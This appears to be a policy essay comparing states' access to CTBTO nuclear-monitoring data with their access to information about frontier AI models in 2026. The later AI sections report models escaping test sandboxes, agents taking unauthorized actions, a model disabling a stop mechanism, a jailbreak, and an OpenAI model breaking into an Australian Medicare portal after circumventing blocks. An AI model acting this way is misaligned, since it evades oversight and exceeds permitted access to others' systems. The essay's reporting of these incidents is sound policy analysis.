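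A right to judge the evidence is of little use to a government that cannot interpret it. Such a government will tend to adopt the judgement of an ally, or of whoever speaks first. The IDC's free expert help partly solves this, because the centre's analysts can study a specific event for the state that asks, but the government has to know what to ask for. The treaty also treats the resulting analysis as the product of the state that requested it. If a small country asked about a powerful neighbour, the analysis would be attributed to the small country, and every other member could see it.

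Describing an event can overlap with judging it. Anyone who reports that an event does not resemble a nuclear explosion is already making a claim about its nature, as the CTBTO's leaders found in 2026.

### North Korea's announced tests

The network's best-known successes are its detections of North Korea's nuclear tests. The CTBTO (2026) reports that the network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. This is good evidence that the network works for explosions of that size, and that no state had to wait for an American announcement to learn that something had happened.

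North Korea's declared tests are much weaker evidence about the rule that states judge the data. North Korea wanted the world to know about the tests, so governments had little to disagree about. The record of these tests also cannot show how many undeclared ones the network would miss.

### The Russian stations that went silent

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Radiation rose in a nearby city, and American experts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The treaty bans nuclear explosions and this was an accident, so nobody needed the monitoring network to prove a violation, but its instruments were well suited to finding out what had blown up.

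Two days later the nearest radioactivity stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. Russian officials told the CTBTO that they had "communication and network issues", according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times. Two more stations, Zalesovo and Bilibino, stopped sending data on 13 August. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation in which the plume reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August and Zalesovo on the 13th, which makes the timing look suspicious. Bilibino fits less well because it is in the far east of Siberia, well outside the area of the simulation. None of this proves tampering, but the Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the failed test, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019).

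The Russian government had a strong legal position. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov called sending data "entirely voluntary for any country". ABC News' *Russia refuses to share data on nuclear explosion, alarming monitors* reported that a CTBTO spokesperson agreed it was not binding. By 20 August Bilibino was working again, as was Peleduy, a fifth station that had not been on the earlier list. Both were sending the missing data, and Zerbo praised the Russian operators' cooperation, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019).

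Four other stations detected an event that coincided with the explosion, the environmental group Bellona reported. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control researcher, argued in Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that the network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. That seems right about whether an explosion happened, but less convincing about what kind of device had exploded, which was the question people were actually asking. Rosatom referred to "isotope power sources", while a chronology kept at the University of Vienna (2019) noted on 26 August that fission isotopes pointed to a reactor accident. Air samples from the nearest stations bear directly on that question, and a small release may thin out before it reaches a station in another country.

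The system's protections were of limited use here because a digital signature shows that nobody has altered a recording but cannot make anyone send one. Equal access meant that all the signatories had the same gap in their data. An AI developer that tests its own model and reports the results is in much the same position as the Russian ministry, because each controls both what is measured and the instrument that measures it.

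### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The hardest case became public on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also said China had concealed its testing by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. The Chinese foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

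Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied the same day that the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that on 22 June 2020 it had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". He said more detailed analysis since then had not changed that finding.

On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, part of the CTBTO's own network, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles (720 km) away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion".

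Floyd then said in a second statement that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18 UTC on the day in question. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so the network's data alone could not show with any confidence what had caused them. Floyd added that the treaty had mechanisms for settling such disputes, but that states could use them only after it entered into force.

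JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from a Japanese research institute, sets the two statements side by side. They do not strictly contradict each other. The first meant that nothing in the data had the characteristics of a nuclear test, and the second meant that the data were too weak to show what the events had been. But a reader with no seismologist to consult could easily have taken the first as clearing China. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, had searched geological databases and found no seismic event at Lop Nur that day. Their *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* cited Floyd's first statement in support, and found the satellite pictures inconclusive too.

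The IDC's bulletin did not list the signals at 09:18. Kitov found that its only event in the region that day was a stronger one at 10:38, which Kitov thought too strong for anyone to mistake for a possible test. A government that relied on the bulletin would have had no reason to ask about Lop Nur, while one that searched the raw recordings could have found the signals at any time since June 2020. Kitov searched by comparison with past events and found 12 possible events in the region on 22 June. Most of the events found over three days fell in working hours and probably came from mining and other industry, and no analyst had yet reviewed them.

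Because the raw data were open, outsiders could check the American claim quickly, although few governments have an institute able to do so. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, found the 09:18 signal independently and published its reading on 19 February, two days after Yeaw spoke. The signal had strong compressional waves compared with its shear waves, which can point to an explosion. But natural earthquakes can look the same, particularly with only one good station to go by, and NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

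The size of the supposed explosion is just as uncertain. NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that a tremor of magnitude 2.75 would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT, or to hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if China had used a large cavity. SWP gives the State Department's estimate as 10 tons and multiplies it by 20 to 40 to allow for a cavity. It considers the resulting 200 to 400 tons too much for a permitted experiment with chemical explosives, and therefore thinks a nuclear explosion is likely. This argument is close to circular, because the larger figure depends on assuming that China was hiding something. The nuclear analyst Christopher Wright argues in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that, without a cavity, a chemical explosion of only a few tons could have caused the shaking.

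SWP also reads the second tremor as the cavity collapsing after the blast. That is possible, and it would reconcile Yeaw's single explosion with the CTBTO's two events. However, Floyd's coordinates for the two events are almost 60 km apart, and a cavity collapses at the site of the blast. The explanation therefore works only if at least one of the positions is badly wrong, which may well be the case with signals this weak.

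An inspection might have settled the matter if it had come soon enough. Inspectors could look for hidden cavities with instruments that measure gravity and electrical resistance at the surface. But the treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 km across. The two positions would not fit inside one area, so someone would first have had to locate the events more precisely. China probably has the data to do so. Paul Richards, an American seismologist, told Science that China's earthquake agency runs a large network that is mostly closed to outsiders, and he suggested encouraging China to point to the relevant recordings. However, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish institute PISM, reports that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

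The United States may also have intelligence beyond the seismic readings, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it did. So a state like Germany, with full rights to the shared data, still had to decide how far to trust a claim that might rest on evidence it could not see. SWP advised the German government to take seriously the possibility that China had tested, while acknowledging that the evidence was inconclusive and that more information from Washington would help.

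## Did training and equipment make the right usable?

Germany had its own seismologists to ask about Lop Nur. Other signatories had the same right to the recordings but no way to open them. In August 2025, almost 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, 34 of its 187 signatories still had no access to the data, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The other 153 had about 2,000 authorized users between them, and the CTBTO wrote that some of those states "make limited use of the information".

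The data are free, but before a state can read them it must open a secure account with the CTBTO, name the people who may log in, and designate an institution as its NDC. Jamaica's is the Earthquake Unit at the University of the West Indies. The centre needs computers, software that can read the network's files, and a connection that can carry them. It also needs analysts who can tell an ordinary recording from an odd one, and it must replace them when they leave.

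A state only has to sign the treaty to qualify for this help. Yemen signed in 1996 and has never ratified, but people from Yemen attended a course in Vienna in 2024, and the CTBTO installed equipment at Yemen's NDC in 2025.

### What the courses teach

The CTBTO's introductory online course gives a fair idea of what a new analyst has to learn. It starts with the history of the treaty and the four kinds of monitoring station. Students then learn basic Linux, how to send a request to Vienna's message system from a command line, and how to subscribe to bulletins. They get an introduction to Geotool, the main program NDC staff use to review events by hand, and a tutorial in WEB-GRAPE, which models how the wind carries radioactive material. More of the course is about getting data from Vienna than about interpreting it.

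Staff can take the course at any time, and parts of it are available in all the UN languages. But the CTBTO wants applicants who already work at an NDC or hold an account, and who have some experience of this kind of analysis. They have to apply through their foreign ministry or their country's mission to the organization. So a state without an NDC would probably have to designate one before it had any suitable applicants.

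More advanced teaching takes place in person. The CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes a 2024 course in Vienna on radioactive particles, with participants from 12 countries, including Ghana, Niger, Senegal and Thailand. A monitoring station draws air through a filter and measures the radiation from the particles it traps. An analyst then has to work out which substances produced the peaks in that measurement and whether they are unusual for that station. This takes practice, because hospitals and reactors also release radioactive material.

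In 2025 about 560 people took part in 24 training events and meetings, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Only six of the 24 were courses for NDCs. Eight trained monitoring station operators, who keep the data flowing but don't have to interpret them. The rest were workshops and expert meetings, including workshops for French-speaking centres in Tunisia and Spanish-speaking ones in Peru.

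The CTBTO also sponsors experts from developing countries to attend Working Group B, the committee in which members discuss how the monitoring system should work. Sixteen experts took part in 2025, from states such as Kenya, Uganda, Madagascar and Bolivia. This sponsorship has more to do with influence than with analysis, but the committee's decisions also affect what analysts need to know. At its late-summer session that year, the group agreed to let a machine-learning program called NET-VISA produce the initial list of events that analysts in Vienna work from. A government that wants to know why an event is missing from the bulletin will now need people who understand that program as well as people who can read a seismogram. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, has since asked the CTBTO to be transparent about its uses of artificial intelligence and to consult members on them.

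### Computers and software

Trained staff also need equipment to receive and analyse the data, so the CTBTO donates packages of it, called Capacity Building Systems. It installed ten in 2025, in countries including Mexico, South Africa, Eswatini and the Solomon Islands. In Algiers, CTBTO staff trained the centre's employees once the equipment was in place. Centres can also use an online help desk.

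The accompanying software, "NDC in a box", includes the same version of the program for analysing radioactivity measurements that analysts in Vienna use. A small centre can therefore repeat their work step by step and catch an analyst's slip. The software is less useful for catching a flaw in the method, since the same program given the same data will tend to make the same mistake. Adding recordings from its own country's seismometers gives a centre a more independent check, and the CTBTO has made this easier through upgrades since 2021. A local instrument may pick up a small event nearby that the worldwide network barely registers.

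### National Data Centres for All

In 2022 the CTBTO launched an initiative called National Data Centres for All, so that every signatory could obtain and analyse the data. It sends equipment mainly to the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. By the end of 2025, 13 states had created or reactivated their accounts, 17 had established or re-established a national data centre, and 19 had received equipment. Somalia, which had signed the treaty only in September 2023, and Latvia were the latest to set up centres.

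Those numbers are modest, but if the 13 accounts had stayed closed, the number of signatories without access in 2025 would have been in the mid-forties rather than 34. The words "reactivated" and "re-established" indicate that some of these states had been connected before and had let it lapse, so a count of centres founded is a poor guide to how many are working at any given time. The CTBTO doesn't say how many of the 17 were new.

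Equipment can decline after installation, as it has at some monitoring stations. Under the treaty, each host country must pay to run its auxiliary seismic stations, and the CTBTO acknowledges that this has been a significant challenge for developing countries whose stations don't belong to a larger, well-maintained network. Two Indonesian stations came back into operation in 2025, and stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka needed work to stabilize them. The CTBTO's communications network was available 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%, largely because of long power cuts and maintenance work at some station sites. A donated computer in a poor country's NDC may well face the same difficulties, with fewer people in Vienna noticing when it stops working.

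The G-77 seems to have had this in mind in August 2026 when it called for more training to "bridge the gap between equipment and personnel". The group made that call as a supporter of the initiative.

### Attending a course and analysing an event

The CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 NDC staff and station operators from all 187 signatories since 1999. That averages nearly 500 a year, close to the number who attended events in 2025, so the total may well count some people several times. More importantly, almost one in five signatories still had no official access to the data, so their trainees had no official way to apply their training at home.

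Download figures come closer to measuring use. Users of one CTBTO streaming service retrieved an average of 600 gigabytes a month in 2024 and 1.8 terabytes a month by the end of 2025. These figures are totals for all users, so a few large institutes that began streaming from more stations could account for most of the growth. A computer can also download recordings continuously without anyone looking at them. When it wrote its report for 2025, the CTBTO was still assessing the initiative's impact by analysing how the new centres use the data and interviewing their staff. More than 25 years after its first training courses, it was also developing measures of how well the training works.

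Better evidence comes from NDCs whose staff have done work that a beginner could not. Specialists from 25 centres tested new analysis software from the American NDC and gave feedback on it, which suggests that at least 25 centres have people who know the work well enough to criticize the tools. When the CTBTO ran a large trial of its data centre in 2024, Bolivia, Egypt and Mauritania nominated members of the outside evaluation team, as did Australia, Italy and Spain. Bolivia and Mauritania also had participants on a 2024 course in reading seismic data, so a country can evidently have an expert able to review the CTBTO's work while other staff still need basic training.

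The centres have also pressed for more say in their own meetings. At their 2024 workshop, they asked the CTBTO to consult them on the next workshop's agenda six to nine months in advance. According to its notice *Online meeting to discuss the agenda*, the CTBTO scheduled that consultation for 8 July 2026, five months before the workshop due to open in Montevideo on 7 December.

None of this shows whether a centre founded in 2024 could form its own view of a disputed event. The CTBTO's preparedness exercises for NDCs are probably the best test, because they are partly meant to assess how well the centres perform. The CTBTO says that the exercises and workshops mark "important progress along the learning curve", which is encouraging but hard to check without the scores. When a dispute arose over Lop Nur, NORSAR provided an independent reading, but it had more than half a century of practice.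 It would be unfair to expect the same of Somalia. Still, a new centre that can receive the bulletin but cannot question it gets results faster without becoming much more independent.

### Why states with little interest in bombs joined in

Few governments in the Caribbean or the Pacific expect to detect a nuclear test, but many have to worry about earthquakes and tsunamis, which the same monitoring stations record. Under special agreements, the CTBTO sends data in near-real time to national tsunami warning centres, which can then issue faster and more precise alerts. Cuba and Peru signed the 21st and 22nd of these agreements in 2025.

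The treaty's negotiators did not anticipate such benefits, according to the CTBTO's *Membership Benefits*. Member states later approved the tsunami warnings by consensus, and the European Union wants to treat that decision as a precedent for other civil uses. In The Astana Times' *Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States*, the CTBTO's Robert Floyd says that states use the data every day to monitor earthquakes and possible volcanic activity, and that some of the data help predict the onset of monsoon rains. Researchers can also get free access to selected data, though only 60 people in 13 countries were doing so at the end of 2025.

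It is hard to establish how far the civil uses drew states in, because a government rarely gives a single reason for setting up an office. But the people Floyd met in 2025 included Tonga's minister for meteorology and disaster management and Fiji's minister of lands and mineral resources. Neither would be an obvious choice for a meeting about disarmament alone, which suggests that the civil uses may have been part of the appeal. A government that gets earthquake data from its membership also has a reason to keep paying analysts during long periods when nobody is accused of testing anything. That may be the most valuable thing about the civil uses, since analysts who don't practice reading recordings lose the skill.

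Skill with earthquakes is only partly useful for monitoring nuclear tests. A tsunami centre needs to locate very large earthquakes quickly, whereas the Lop Nur tremor was tiny by comparison and the hard part was identifying its cause. Tsunami work also doesn't teach staff to analyse radioactive air samples. The warning centre may also be in a different building or ministry from the NDC.

### Who pays for it

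Most of the CTBTO's money comes from assessed contributions, the share of the budget that each member owes every year. The budget for 2025 was about $139 million. By the end of that year members had paid roughly 84% of what they owed, leaving about $22 million unpaid. A year earlier they had paid about 95% of the dollar portion and 93% of the euro portion. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that only 104 states had paid in full by 31 December 2025. The United States was not among them, nor was it among the 91 states that the CTBTO listed as having paid their 2026 dues in full by 21 June. Senegal and Zambia had paid in full for both years. China had paid part of its 2026 share.

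Late American payments are an old problem. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States lost its vote in the organization in May 2007 after running up $38 million in arrears since 2002. The United States was supposed to pay nearly a quarter of the budget at the time, and officials in Vienna feared that other countries would follow its example.

Much of the help for poorer members depends on voluntary contributions on top of the dues. The European Union has contributed more than €36 million since 2006, according to its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (2026). EU grants support experts who travel to Working Group B, repairs to auxiliary stations, and the National Data Centres for All initiative, to which Monaco has also contributed. These donors have been reliable so far, but a state that depends on the courses they fund has no claim on the money. Members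 can also let the CTBTO keep a surplus instead of returning it. They gave up $12.4 million of the surplus from 2022 and 2023, of which $9.9 million went to maintaining the monitoring stations and $2.3 million to training.

For 2026 the members approved a budget the same size as in 2025, with no allowance for inflation. By late August the G-77 was speaking of a "liquidity crisis". Norway (2026) opposed across-the-board cuts but conceded that "difficult choices may become unavoidable", and offered to discuss which parts of the system should come first. Training is in a weak position in such a discussion, because everyone can see the gap in the record when a station stops sending data, but nobody in Vienna would notice that an analyst had never taken a course. American critics are also asking for results. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, says any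 further US money for the monitoring network should come with "a series of goals and clear metrics", and a count of course participants is unlikely to meet that demand.

The CTBTO has postponed "until further notice" six events planned for the last four months of 2026. Two were courses for NDC staff, one on analysing underwater sound and the other for advanced users of WEB-GRAPE. The CTBTO gives no reason, but the most likely one is the shortage of cash. Workshops for NDCs in Uruguay and for Arabic-speaking centres were still scheduled for December.

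## What could other governments learn about frontier models in 2026?

A country that signs the nuclear test ban treaty knows which data it can ask for, even if it has no one who can interpret them yet. No treaty gives governments a similar right to information about AI models. In 2026 most governments had to rely on what companies and testers chose to publish and what they could learn by running freely available models themselves. A few, mainly in Europe, could ask for more, but the answer could change within days.

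### What any government could read or test

Developers usually publish a report describing their tests and results with each major model. They choose the tests, run them and decide which results to include. Even a frank report needs careful reading because, according to RUSI, developers acknowledge that many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and that the scores depend on the software around the model and vary partly by chance.

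Some companies publish unwelcome findings. In September Anthropic released a review of four incidents in which its Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A foreign cyber agency could learn a lot from this review, but it had no way to check whether there had been other incidents.

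Many models are released without any published safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had such a result at or before launch. For 813 it found no safety disclosure of any kind. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays these figures from Reuters. The companies may have run tests in private, and the list probably includes many small or slightly altered models that are not frontier models. The figures cover only Chinese firms, so they don't show whether American firms do better.

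AI institutes are more independent of the developers, but they cover far fewer models. By April 2026 Britain's AISI had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before launch, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In August its testers also caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, taking unauthorized actions in the lab. Other governments can read AISI's published findings free, but Britain gets them first. Britain had already acted on the results of AISI's assessment of Mythos Preview by the time the institute published it in April, according to the country's AI minister. AISI also can't publish anything about how a model behaves before release unless the developer hands the model over.

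Independent evaluators also test frontier models. In October a Chinese AI-safety group reported on the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model had better safety controls than its predecessors, but it could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit lapses in monitoring and, on long tasks, obey deceptive instructions. A ministry considering the model would at least know which failures to look for. Evaluators of a closed model depend on the developer for access. RUSI reports that some security researchers were unsure what kind of access a company had given them and how much of the model they could see. A government reading such researchers' reports is unlikely to know more about the tests than they do.

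Governments can test open-weight models without anyone's consent. These models matter more to poorer states than their lag behind the frontier suggests, because they are often the models that companies offer there. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A downloaded copy also stays the same until its owner changes it, so its test results don't go out of date the way AISI's first findings on Mythos Preview did when a newer version appeared under the same name.

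Such tests can also give a government a minimum estimate of what attackers can do. If an open-weight model breaks into a copy of a cyber agency's own network, the agency knows that criminals can do at least that much. It doesn't learn how much more they could do with Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June for selected partners, alongside the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 for the public. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 does but were unlikely to match Mythos 5 in the near term.

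### What the EU can demand

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a legal right to information about models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can request documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, with independent experts if it chooses. RUSI contrasts this with the American order of 2 June. The EU's powers are set out in a published law, whereas the United States uses a classified threshold to decide which models to examine.

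A code of practice adds detail to the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM have signed it. The code asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. A developer could offer the public version of its model, an evaluator could ask for one that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and both could say they were following the code.

The Act's obligations also depend on a company placing its model on the EU market. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped to draft the Act, told Politico in April that this was why the EU had been sidelined over Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had released the model, it would have faced binding duties. The Act could arguably still apply, because EU guidelines also treat a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the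 rights of people there. The Commission said at the time only that it was examining the possible implications. The market condition gives the EU a weaker right to examine a model if a company withholds it because it thinks the model is too dangerous to release.

The AI Office has also had trouble finding people to examine models. The Decoder reports that it has more than 125 staff, but that in the autumn of 2025 some of its leading posts were empty, its pay scales were rigid and hiring took months. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. AISI has no power over developers, which may be one reason they were willing to show it their models.

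These rights belong to the Commission, so Germany benefits from them only indirectly, and Kenya or Mozambique would learn only what the Commission chose to share. And the EU obtained an Anthropic model in 2026 by negotiating.

### Mythos Preview in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it named 11 partner organizations, all of them American. *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times report from 22 April carried by the Miami Herald, says Britain was the only other country to get access. Claudia Plattner, who heads the German cybersecurity agency BSI, met Anthropic employees in San Francisco and gained "meaningful insight" into how the model worked, but her agency did not get the model. An unnamed EU official said the European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without agreeing on how to share the model. Politico asked eight national cyber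 agencies in Europe about their dealings with Anthropic, and only BSI confirmed that it was in talks.

A briefing like this can be accurate and useful. Plattner used hers to warn of "a paradigm change in the nature of cyber threats". But her staff could not check whether Anthropic had described the model correctly, or see what it would do to German systems.

Anthropic said it was keeping the group small for safety and security reasons. Governments and companies had sent it a large number of requests, and it thought they differed in how safely they could evaluate such a powerful model. On 21 April it said it was investigating a report that unauthorized users had accessed a version of Mythos. If the report was right, access was hard to secure even with only a few dozen recipients.

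### The export restriction in June

In April the company had decided who got the model. Two months later the US government took over that decision.

At the start of June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos 5 through ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued a directive barring foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The EU lost its access within days of the offer.

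The government did not publish the directive, but nobody disputes that it existed or that Anthropic withdrew both models. What is known about the directive's cause comes mainly from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, says that Amazon researchers had found a possible jailbreak in Fable 5, a way round its safeguards that drew out information about software weaknesses. Amazon's chief executive discussed it with US officials on the day of the directive. A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and no detailed explanation.

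People close to the matter also said that agencies within the same department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before its release. If so, the agencies either missed the flaw or judged it tolerable, and the department changed its mind within a week. A foreign government that relied on the approval would have been using a judgement that American officials soon dropped.

The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June Anthropic said the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published on 2 July, presumed that the EU would now regain access to Mythos.

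That took more than two months. On 1 July a Commission spokesperson was still looking forward to "intensifying" discussions about Mythos, and said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released its successor. Lifting the ban had allowed Anthropic to share the model with foreigners but gave them no right to receive it, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

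OpenAI's next models faced similar limits in late June. The company announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to "a small group of trusted partners". The evidence for the government's role is weaker than the evidence for the limited release itself. An unnamed source told Axios that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to confine the model to partners the government approved, because it had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* also quotes a staff memo, obtained by The Information, in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". The memo makes the source's account more credible but doesn't show whether OpenAI could have refused.

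### Britain loses its early look

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, the best placed of the foreign testers. The Financial Times broke the story and called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Anthropic did not explain its decision, though it announced that only certain American organizations could use the model and that it was working with the government to admit others. The British government pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. At that stage, the omission could still have been one company's choice about one model.

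On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a senior American official as saying this had been policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before, unless American reviewers had already finished with it. Neither company would comment.

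According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. AISI could presumably have bought access to these models like any other customer. But it would have missed the chance to report a flaw before the public could exploit it, and customers don't get a version of the model with its safeguards off.

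The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. The Straits Times noted that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it. The best confirmation came from Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who said publicly on 12 October that AISI would keep its access to models before release. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest ones. Asked whether the deal would last, he warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

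On 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the access as restored. They put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute's position had been in doubt for 40 days, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

### Security and the allies' objections

Whoever holds a model that finds unknown software flaws can use it to repair systems or to attack them, so US officials wanted to secure American systems before anyone else received such a model. They also worried about foreign spies, criminals and rogue insiders getting hold of these models, and about China in particular. Each new recipient adds another place from which access could leak, as Anthropic's investigation in April suggested.

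Foreign banks and hospitals run much of the same software, however, and their defenders need time to fix it too. Within a week of the June directive, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries called on the government to lift it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the purpose because allies were supposed to be using the models for defence. Chatham House argued that shutting out allies and their AI institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in an emergency such as a global financial crash. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls, so that they would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

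The June directive is hard to defend even on security grounds. It treated users differently by nationality, although a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. It also didn't apply to OpenAI's models. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Toner had also expected that models from OpenAI and Google could do this.

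The September request is easier to defend, since it aimed only to give American defenders a few weeks' head start. That would have been a reason to give AISI a model second, but still before release, and it was a poor reason to leave AISI out altogether. The institute already handles developers' secrets, and it might find problems that American reviewers miss. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks it has more capacity overall than its US counterpart.

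Good arguments may not be enough. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects Washington to keep treating its lead in AI as a security asset, and says any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal is some evidence against his view, but Narayan had reportedly lobbied for it, and few other governments can offer Washington as much in return as Britain can.

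### The Medicare portal

In all these disputes, the governments at least knew that the model existed. But when one of OpenAI's internal models broke into a government website in June, Australia did not know that the model existed.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said on 24 September that OpenAI's researchers had asked the model to look into public spending on medicine. The model ran into repeated blocks and looked for ways round them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. The model, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to send the server instructions through the public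 reporting page without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Albanese said that investigators did not believe it had accessed personal information, though they were still at work.

The news took three months to reach the people responsible for responding to it:

| Date | What happened |
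|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The model gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review of past training and testing |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
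| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the national cybersecurity centre |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the breach. It had documented what its model had done by about day 55, but told no one in Australia for another 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The same account, citing the Guardian, says that Australia's acting prime minister met Altman in early September and that Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI apologized for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference*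 (2026), Albanese called the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable.

Australia would not have received a warning from any of the usual sources. Developers' reports and institutes' findings mostly cover models that a company has released or is about to release, and this model was for internal use. An evaluation could not have replaced the missing message either, because Australia needed to know that a particular model had done something to a particular server.

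On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One says it should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That title overstates the commitment, because the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government does plan AI safety legislation for 2027. In the United States, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Those reports would help Australia only if someone shared them with its government.

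### Did any of this amount to meaningful access?

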